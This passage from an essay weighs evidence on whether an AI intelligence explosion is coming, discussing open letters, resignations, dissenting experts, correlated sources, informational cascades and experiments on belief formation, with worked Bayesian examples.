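The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July claims less than either. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they want mechanisms for later use and do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the launch-day list, which had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 5% could sign without contradiction, because a precaution can be worthwhile even if it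 will probably not be needed.

AI researchers can worry about the automation of AI research while being sceptical that explosive growth will follow. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and sixteen expressed scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least eleven did both.

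Some AI leaders say that the singularity, or at least its threshold, has arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported this in August, but it defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. A modest speed-up would satisfy that definition. Readers also can't infer much about each author's own timetable from a signature on a joint paper. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Hinton as expecting AI to close the gap with Einstein within about twenty years, but "maybe not in the next few".

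### Access, interest and selection

A statement about a claim other than the one in question can still be some evidence that a singularity is coming, when people would be less likely to make that statement if no singularity were coming. How much less likely depends on who is speaking.

Company researchers have evidence that outsiders, including professors, lack. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data needed to detect an intelligence explosion exists only inside the companies, which use new systems internally first. One of their main figures comes from inside Anthropic, which reports that the share of its AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

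But insiders' private evidence helps outsiders only if the insiders would also have shared evidence that pointed the other way. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession about Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If a company would publish a rising figure but withhold a flat one, readers should expect to see rising figures whether or not a singularity is approaching.

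Commercial interest also makes these statements more likely even if no singularity is coming. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing, and investors can take a warning that AI may soon build itself as a sign that the product is powerful. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing before the listing to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Warnings also invite regulation, which can work against a company's commercial interest. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, and a company gives up much less by asking for a slowdown that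 binds everyone than by slowing down by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher also applies to where researchers work. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading laboratories. Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 researchers believe in an intelligence explosion, and that half of the believers and a tenth of the others join the laboratories. Believers would then make up 68% of researchers at the laboratories (150 of 220) and 19% of those elsewhere (150 of 780). The two groups would have opposite majorities, but neither majority would give an outsider any evidence beyond the original 30%.

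Field and colleagues found a roughly similar divide. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Their own sample was also selective, because they recruited partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

### A resignation and a signature

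A statement is harder to fake when the speaker gives up something to make it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Elon Musk gave up nothing when he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay.

The following invented numbers show how much it can matter whether researchers give something up to express a belief. Suppose that 60% of well-placed researchers would believe the singularity claim if it were true, and 20% would believe it if it were false. Five per cent of believers resign in protest, and no non-believers do. Ninety per cent of believers sign an open letter, and so do 60% of non-believers, because its proposal is sensible regardless of the claim.

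| What one researcher does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns | 3% | 1% | 3 | 25% |
| Signs the letter | 78% | 66% | 1.18 | 11.6% |

The resignation is much stronger evidence, but its ratio of 3 is the most that any sacrifice could achieve here. A sacrifice screens out people who don't mean what they say, but not those who are sincere and mistaken, and in this example a fifth of researchers would believe the claim even if it were false.

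The weight of a resignation also depends on how the reader heard of it. The ratio of 3 applies to a researcher she picked in advance. If she hears only that someone at a company of 300 such researchers has resigned, the ratio falls to about 1.05, because at least one resignation was about 95% likely even if the claim is false, assuming the researchers decide independently. She would learn more from the number of resignations than from hearing that there was at least one.

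A product delay is evidence of what a company believes only if the company chose it. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities, as Fortune reported in July. Those delays are evidence of what the officials believed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz disputes how reliably it does so, arguing that the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

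An expert's warning can carry more weight when giving it means publicly changing their mind. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Something probably had to change before Christiano would say this, whereas someone who had always predicted disaster would have said it anyway. Still, people could lose control of an AI system without technological progress becoming ten times faster, so his warning bears on the singularity only indirectly.

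### The dissenters

Eminent people disagree with these warnings, so a reader who defers only to the signatories has chosen her answer in advance. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, as HotNews noted in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The French outlet Alliancy reported that month that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. In a September article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technologist and science fiction novelist Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

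These objections bear on different parts of the forecast. If LeCun is right, the current approach will not lead to AGI, but another could, and language models that speed up research might help people find it. Marcus's point is about a system that exists today. Most people who expect a singularity some years from now could agree with him, so his point should hardly change a forecast.

Naam's objection is the most direct because it conflicts with Amodei's report that progress has sped up sharply, though the two may be measuring different things. Flat results are compatible with Chan and colleagues' view that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they are somewhat more likely if there is no powerful feedback loop, so they should slightly lower a reader's confidence that one exists.

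Less famous dissenters accept the facts but dispute what they mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes observers who see researchers' use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, and others who compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports similar doubts about Anthropic's account.

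Sceptics have incentives of their own. LeCun left Meta and co-founded a company that builds a different kind of AI, so doubts about language models suit his business. Marcus has a public reputation as a critic to maintain. In universities, scepticism can be the safer option. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise look as though they don't know enough, and another participant said that raising an intelligence explosion risked getting "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An example of scepticism that goes against the speaker's interests would be an Anthropic employee announcing, shortly before the company's stock market listing, that it had exaggerated its progress.

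### Building AI and forecasting it

People who defer to AI builders assume that those builders are also good at predicting AI. Builders know things that matter for this forecast, such as which experiments failed and how much human help the systems still need. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remember the objections of two and four years ago and saw them "turn out to be false". That is a reason to discount the sceptics who made those objections, but it is weaker evidence about the next stage, because a method can overcome every early obstacle and still fail at a later one.

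Building models also trains a different skill from forecasting. An engineer finds out within days or weeks whether a change to a model worked and can correct a bad intuition, but nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting the whole research economy over five years. The claim also depends on power stations, factories and regulators, about which a machine-learning researcher may know no more than the reader. The September paper's author list reflects this by including an economist, a philosopher and several policy researchers, but that breadth doesn't show whether the group forecasts well.

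A reader can therefore give the builders' views more weight on some steps of the argument than on others. The builders are the best available source on how much AI already contributes to AI research, subject to the incentives already described. They have relevant knowledge about whether that contribution will grow until AI does nearly all the work, but no proven record of predicting it. The case for deferring to them over economists or engineers in other industries is weak on whether technology as a whole would then move ten times faster.

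## The view that retellings count only as far as their sources are independent

A third view, between the sceptic's dismissal of repeated stories and the layperson's deference to them, is that a retelling can be evidence, but only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to repeat the story if it were false. For example, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and 22 people put their names to the September paper on automating AI research. Those numbers are much weaker evidence if most of these people took their view from the same few papers and colleagues than if each reached it alone.

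### Followers and rumours

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He gives two cases in which it is a mistake to decide by counting how many other experts take each side. In the first, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them give a novice no more reason to accept his opinion than he does alone. In the second, someone hears a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically from the same source, so the fourth telling adds no evidence to the first.

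The followers' opinions add nothing because the novice has already counted the guru's. Goldman points out that unreliability can't be the reason, since followers who believe exactly what the guru believes are right exactly as often as he is.

The argument has a Bayesian form. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first person believes it, and Y the event that the second person does. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is:

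P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first opinion, and the second bracket is what the second opinion adds. A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1/1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who repeats 80% of the guru's claims, or only 40%, without regard to their truth, because 0.8/0.8 and 0.4/0.4 also equal 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

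A second opinion therefore adds weight only if the second person is more likely to share the first person's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have evidence that did not come from the first, as another eyewitness or a scientist who ran a separate experiment would. Or the second person may hear the first one's reasons, look for flaws that the first never considered, and agree only after failing to find any.

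The second route matters for AI because nearly everyone who discusses an intelligence explosion got the idea from someone else. An engineer who learned it from Good's paper and then spent years testing whether AI systems can improve AI systems is still independent of Good in the relevant sense, since she could have found that they can't. By contrast, The Christian Science Monitor would probably have run its article about Kurzweil's forecast whether or not he was right.

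People can agree without having copied each other. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two witnesses who have never met are each right 90% of the time. The second witness has a 50% chance of saying the claim is true, but that chance rises to 82% once the first has said so. They agree so often because both respond to the truth. Their reports are independent in the sense that matters here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one report doesn't change the probability of the other.

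### Choosing whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He accepts that it is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing.

An invented example shows how a copied opinion could be evidence. Suppose half of all gurus are good, and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are bad, and are right only 50% of the time. If a guru of unknown quality endorses a claim, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Suppose also that people who know a guru's record follow a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and that followers repeat everything their guru says. Learning that this guru has such a follower raises the ratio to 0.41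 / 0.09, or about 4.6.

The follower never examined the claim, but did examine the guru. The second bracket in Goldman's formula is now greater than 1, because a guru who endorses a true claim is more likely to be a good guru, and good gurus attract more followers. His algebra is still correct, but we can't infer that a person adds no evidence just because they copy.

Two followers who chose separately raise the ratio to about 7.1, and five raise it to just under 9, but it cannot exceed 9, the ratio for a guru already known to be good. If people choose gurus for their charisma, the ratio stays at 2.3 however many followers there are. An investor who checked Kurzweil's earlier predictions before adopting his forecast therefore adds a little evidence for it, while one who adopted it because the book was thrilling adds none. The same applies to people who repeat a famous sceptic.

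### The arithmetic of double counting

Treating copies as separate sources can lead to large errors. Suppose a reader gives the singularity claim a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and hears five reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and her probability should rise to 71%. If they are five copies of one report, the ratio is 3, and her probability should rise only to 2.9%.

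Treating repeated reports as independent can also make a reader too sceptical. A reader who starts at 50% and sees five independent sceptical reports, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, should fall to 0.4%. If all five reports repeat one analyst, she should fall only to 25%.

Most real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. A standard piece of statistics handles the simplest of them. Suppose each of n tellers gives a noisy reading of the truth, with a normally distributed error of variance σ², and that any two tellers' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent tellers has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tellers who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

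m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 tellers and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.26. If their average reading would have a ratio of 3 from a single teller, then all 100 together have a ratio of about 3^3.26, or 36. The reader who started at 1% ends at about 27%.

| Correlation between tellers' errors | Independent tellers that 100 are worth | Credence for a reader who starts at 1% |
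|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9% |

Nobody has measured r for people who talk about the singularity, and the table shows how much the reader's credence depends on it. A credence of 27% mostly reflects her guess that r is 0.3. But whatever r is, m never exceeds 1/r, however large n becomes. With a correlation of 0.3, going from a hundred tellers to a million raises her credence only from 27% to 28%, so she can safely ignore tellers beyond about the first hundred.

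Authors' errors can also be correlated when none of them has copied anyone. Henry Adams forecast runaway acceleration from the growth in coal output, decades before I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. If people are drawn to stories in which progress accelerates without limit, two authors who never met can make the same mistake for the same reason. A reader who finds no citations linking them has ruled out copying but hasn't shown that their errors are independent.

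*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) shows that averaging experts' probabilities can go wrong for a related reason. In its example, an urn contains 25 white and 25 black marbles, and someone secretly marks one. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others, and she takes the share of white marbles in the jar as her probability that the marked one is white. If she says 70%, a listener who trusts her should say 70%. A second expert then sees a jar with the same marked marble and also says 70%. The listener should stay at 70% if the other nine marbles are the same ones, but go to 84%, higher than either expert's figure, if they have been replaced with a fresh draw. When the experts share about half their evidence, Weatherson's rule of thumb gives about 77%.

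The effect is larger for improbable claims. Suppose a listener starts at 1%, and two experts who also started there have each moved to 10% on entirely separate evidence. Each expert's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 11, so together the evidence multiplies them by 121, and the listener should end at 55%. If both experts formed their view from one paper, the listener should end at 10%. So even though both experts are fairly doubtful, the listener should think a singularity more likely than not if their evidence is separate. Weatherson thinks that full independence is rare, since experts usually share training, and that a novice can't easily tell which knowledge they share. The listener should therefore end somewhere between 10% and 55%, but has no simple way to find out where.

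### When one sighting outweighs two blanks

Even complete independence doesn't justify siding with the majority. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) gives the example of island fishermen who want to know whether there are sharks in the water. The prior probability is 10%. Three equally good observers watch from separate hills. If there are sharks, each has a 5% chance of spotting a fin, independently of the others, and if there are none, nobody sees one. One observer reports a fin and the other two report nothing. The majority says there are no sharks, but the one sighting proves that there are.

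Lahno notes that the example doesn't need perfect observers. If each of them wrongly reports a fin once in a thousand watches, one sighting and two reports of no fin still raise the probability of sharks from 10% to about 83%. Three reports of no fin lower it only to about 8.7%. A sighting counts for more because an observer is much less likely to report a fin wrongly than to miss sharks that are there. Condorcet's jury theorem, in its usual form, leaves out this difference because it assumes that each judge is equally likely to be right whichever answer is true.

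Some disagreements about AI resemble the island. If one laboratory had measured a feedback loop in which each generation of AI sped up research more than the last, the failure of ten others to see one would be weak evidence against it, because their systems might not yet be good enough to show it. A demonstration that some unavoidable bottleneck caps research speed could likewise outweigh many enthusiastic reports of progress. But a "sighting" of a singularity is usually an interpretation of ambiguous trends, and people misread those far more often than once in a thousand times. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the same as the rate of true sightings, the fishermen would learn nothing from one report of a fin.

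### How a crowd can stop learning

A group of sensible people can start with independent evidence and lose most of it by listening to one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this loss through informational cascades. A cascade begins when a person who has seen how earlier people acted does best to copy the person just before them, regardless of their own information.

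Suppose a singularity is as likely as not, and researchers announce in turn whether they expect one. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way two times out of three, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Each hears the earlier announcements but doesn't see the evidence behind them.

The first researcher says what her evidence suggests, so the second can work out what she saw. If his evidence agrees, he says the same, and if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel and he goes with his own. Suppose both say yes. The third researcher infers two favourable pieces of evidence, with a combined ratio of 4. Even if her own piece is unfavourable, it only cuts the ratio to 2, so she says yes too. The fourth knows that she would have said yes regardless, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in the same position as she was and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

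Nobody in this line has made a mistake, but the group may well be wrong. The first two pieces of evidence are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel and the next pair starts over. So one time in five, the line settles permanently on the wrong answer. If 101 researchers had published their evidence instead, most of it would have supported the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

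An outsider who understands the process should move from 50% to 80% after the first two yeses, and stay there after the hundredth. She should also expect such agreement to be fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. If one new piece of unfavourable evidence, as strong as anyone's private piece, becomes public, the ratio drops to 2. The next researcher with unfavourable evidence then finds the evidence evenly balanced and follows her own. A consensus of hundreds can break up over a single result, so a sudden fashion for predicting an AI winter wouldn't mean that hundreds of people had each found something new.

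A cascade can form only when people see each other's conclusions without the reasons. Researchers publish their data and arguments, so a pure cascade is less likely among them than among journalists, investors or people deciding whether to sign a letter their colleagues have signed.

Rational followers at least know how little later opinions add to the evidence. In 2010, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modelled people who don't know this. These naive followers treat every earlier opinion as if it rested only on that person's private evidence, and they can become very confident and wrong.

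Suppose five people state their odds in turn, starting from even odds, and each has evidence that favours or opposes a singularity by 3 to 1. The second person correctly multiplies his own ratio by the first person's. The third multiplies her ratio by the odds of both, but the second person's odds include the first person's evidence, so that evidence counts twice. If the fourth and fifth people do the same, the first person's evidence counts eight times in the fifth person's odds, and the second person's counts four times. If those first two had evidence for a singularity and the other three had evidence against it, the fifth person ends with odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.98%, whereas counting each person's evidence once gives 25%.

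In this model, the earliest speakers have by far the most influence, and adding more speakers makes the error worse. The story of the singularity has circulated since the 1950s, so a naive reader could have counted the same few early tellers many times in their estimate.

### What people do with repeated sources

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people double count information even when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased signal. In one round, one group saw all four signals, which were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate was the average of these signals, 7.75.

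The other group saw the first computer's 12 and then three messages that each averaged the 12 with one of the other signals: 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants had the same information, because they could double each average and subtract 12. Someone who averages the four messages without this correction gets 9.88, which gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight when it should have 25%.

Many participants largely ignored the overlap between messages. On Enke and Zimmermann's measure of neglect, the median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. Most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost completely, and higher stakes barely helped. The neglect essentially disappeared when there were only two messages, and the vast majority of people gave the right answer after seeing the overlapping and separate versions together, so they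 were able to correct for the overlap but hadn't noticed that they needed to.

A reader of AI stories has a harder task than these participants because she has no diagram of who talked to whom. But the participants had five minutes with unfamiliar numbers, while someone who follows AI closely has years to learn which commentators rely on which forecasts.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used material closer to ordinary news. In their first experiment, 240 people read invented articles about the Japanese economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. A second group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A third group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert.

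Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the first group. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13, and the 2-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants were good at picking out the experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply overlooked the names.

Yousif and colleagues raise a defence of this behaviour. If four journalists choose the same expert, that expert may be unusually good, just as a guru's followers can be evidence of his quality. The researchers tried to rule this out by replacing the journalists with students writing about a Swedish tax policy, and the result hardly changed, at 12 points for several sources and 11 for one. But the students might still have picked the most persuasive source they could find, so the defence could still hold.

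In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Agreement among these participants rose by 20 points with separate sources and 14 points with a single source. The six-point difference was not statistically significant, but with only about forty people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

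People did discount a single source when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a school. Several student witnesses raised belief by 23 points over the baseline, while one witness quoted in several articles raised it by only 4. Perhaps this is because repeating one person's sighting obviously adds no new sightings, whereas readers of an economic forecast are unsure what evidence the expert saw. A singularity forecast is much more like an economic forecast than a bear sighting.

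Later experiments narrowed the finding. A team led by the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai at the University of New South Wales repeated the tax-policy study but told some participants that the sources had used different data and methods. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, those participants found several sources more convincing than one. The team found the same with invented election polls when it made clear that the pollsters had worked separately. People still gave some extra weight to repetition of a single source.

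The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 132 people up to ten invented social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. Confidence rose at first whether the posts cited one expert or many. It then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise for those who saw new ones. A second experiment with 146 people found a similar pattern for posts opposing the crops. So people do take repetition of a source into account, at least when they see ten posts in a row and each names its expert.

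People hear stories about AI over many years, mixed in with everything else, and often forget where they heard them. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* comes closer to those conditions. Across three experiments, 718 people read news headlines, some of them repeated among many others, and later rated how true they seemed. Repetition raised belief by the same amount whether one person had shared a headline several times or several people had each shared it once. The researchers think that repeated ideas become easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. The headlines reported past events, so the size of the effect could differ for forecasts.

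### Where AI forecasts come from

Some AI forecasters have worried about double counting in their own community. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported "timelines" (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive) had worked them out for themselves. If so, people were probably treating one another's figures as independent when all the knowledge behind them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them overconfident, and they might think the question was largely settled because they kept hearing the same answer.

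The figure of ten was an illustration, and Clarke offered the whole claim as a suspicion. Clarke also used the post to launch a survey asking people whom they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 readers of two online forums answered. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo (a co-author of *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of Open Philanthropy).

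This supports part of the suspicion. Much of the deference went to a handful of people, and the survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views seemed to share assumptions or arguments. But many respondents claimed to have a view of their own, which would be unexpected if everybody was copying. They may have overstated their independence, since it carries some prestige in these circles. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the forums' other readers, let alone AI researchers or the public.

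If everyone's opinion could be traced to ten people, its value as evidence would still depend on how independent those ten were. If they were fully independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who started with a 1% probability of a singularity would end at 99.8%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the ten would count as only 2.7 independent people, and the reader would end at about 16%. How much the ten have in common therefore matters far more than whether a hundred or a hundred thousand people repeat them.

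A commenter on Clarke's post argued that someone who hears "AI is N years away" followed by technical reasons may feel persuaded by the reasons when they are really deferring to the speaker. The speaker may also leave out counterarguments. Another commenter described the opposite habit, in which members of a group hear a sceptic such as Gary Marcus dismiss current AI and become even surer that AGI is close. This reaction would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to be sceptical when AGI was near than when it was far off.

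A third commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it, and those people turned out to have heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. All these reports therefore counted as evidence from one source. According to the commenter, the prediction came true about a year later. Finding a single source behind a popular belief is a reason to weigh that source carefully, not to think the belief false.

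The idea of an intelligence explosion can likewise be traced from Good through Vinge and Kurzweil to today's commentators. As retellings, the later accounts add little evidence beyond Good's original.

Evidence for the idea can come from a different source than the idea itself. Good had no AI research programme to measure, so Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI completes under high-level supervision can't be a repetition of his claim. His story may still have influenced what the company chose to measure and how readers interpret the result. But unlike a retelling, a measurement can turn out differently from what the people making it hoped.

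New evidence also gets retold. The September paper relied on one set of estimates for diminishing returns. If those estimates are too optimistic, all 22 authors and every journalist who reported the paper share the error. A reader who sees Anthropic's 26% figure in the company's own post, in the paper and in a dozen news articles has seen one measurement. Likewise, ten sceptical essays that rely on the eighteen-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity contain one finding about semiconductors.

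## The view that a story counts for the argument it contains or the events it causes

On this view, a story about the singularity that adds nothing as a retelling can still matter for its reasoning or its consequences. Readers should consider what argument it contains and who has acted on it much more than how many people have told it.

### Changing a mind without a new fact

A member of an online forum said that Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine had changed his mind. It seemed to follow from things he already believed but had never put together. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, concluded that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as scientific progress continued, and eventually quit his job and moved to Berkeley to work on the problem.

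A sceptic on the forum asked how one paragraph of ordinary prose could justify this, since Good had reported no experiment or measurement. Another member replied that Good had pointed out an inconsistency in the convert's beliefs rather than supplied evidence, and that an honest person can't ignore an inconsistency once they notice it. But the same member also noted that the convert had never explained which of his beliefs implied an intelligence explosion.

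Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) sets out a philosophical version of this puzzle, called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory, although nobody had learned anything new about Mercury. If someone is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are both 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the theory H unchanged.

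The philosopher Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that physicists did learn something new when they discovered that Einstein's theory implied the orbit. An ideal reasoner would see every consequence of a theory at once, but people have to work the consequences out. They can be unsure whether a theory implies a known fact, and discovering that it does can rightly raise their credence in the theory. Good himself wrote about "dynamic probability", which changes through thought alone, as when a chess player revises an estimate of winning before any piece moves.

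This invented example shows how far Good's paragraph could move a reader's estimate. She thinks there is a 60% chance that people will build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual task, and a 90% chance that such a machine could design a better one. She has never connected these beliefs, and she gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance. If an explosion requires only a machine that can design a better one, her beliefs imply a chance of at least 54%. But an explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink from one round to the next, which Good doesn't discuss in that paragraph. If she gives that a 30% chance, her beliefs imply only about a 16% chance of an explosion.

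So reading the paragraph can justify tripling her estimate, but it can also mislead her into multiplying it by ten. She could also resolve the inconsistency by deciding that 60% was too high. Another commenter on the forum noted that making beliefs more consistent can make them less accurate. The commenter gave the example of physicists, who keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two conflict, because each works well in its own area.

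### Who made the argument

Once a reader understands an argument, the standing of the person who made it should matter much less. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

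Yudkowsky thought that expert opinion is connected to the truth in a similar way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. For a reader who knows the arguments fully, this gives:

P(claim | argument and expert belief) = P(claim | argument)

Suppose an argument has a likelihood ratio of 4 for a reader who can check every step, and an expert's endorsement would have a ratio of 3 for someone who hadn't heard the argument. If the expert believes the claim only because of this argument, the two together still have a ratio of 4, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 10% to 31%. Multiplying the ratios to get 12 would raise it to 57%, but that counts the argument twice. Endorsements from a thousand more people convinced by the same argument would still leave it at 31%.

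The word "fully" matters a lot here. Yudkowsky allowed that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take thirty years of experience. One commenter objected that the arguments people publish are often a small part of what convinced them. Another worried about popular cranks, whose audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical details. Yudkowsky gave global warming as a case where someone who tries to check the evidence on their own will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority.

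Part of Good's paragraph is much easier to check than climate science. Anyone can see that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's reputation as a mathematician adds nothing on that point. But rereading Good can't settle whether AI research can progress fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That is a factual question, and the opinion of someone who has studied it still counts. Lewis's advice to defer to experts is most persuasive on this question, which most singularity stories leave out.

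### The futures nobody described

An argument can also mislead by being the only one a reader has considered. Suppose she divides the future into ten broad possibilities, gives each 10%, and then reads a detailed case for a singularity that makes it seem twice as likely relative to the others. Her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If equally good writers had made the case for each of the other nine, the relative weights of all ten would have doubled and her estimate would be back at 10%. Her estimate rose because nobody had written the other nine cases, even though nothing in the singularity story was wrong.

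In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar effect with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When a diagram left out several major causes, people should have added the probability of those causes to the branch for "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. A reader who has met a hundred stories about runaway AI, and none about a century of slow and uneven progress, probably underestimates how likely the slow century is. Someone who reads only articles about AI bubbles is likely to make the opposite mistake.

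Familiarity does have one legitimate use. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that people can't estimate a likelihood ratio until they understand a hypothesis well enough to predict what they would see if it were true. Someone who has never thought through an intelligence explosion can't say what the year before one would look like. A detailed story can help them picture that year, but not estimate how likely the same observations would be if no explosion were coming.

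### A scenario with dates in it

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a track record. It suggests that a reader who didn't notice the scenario's publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote the narrative of *AI 2027*, so his praise is not an independent assessment.

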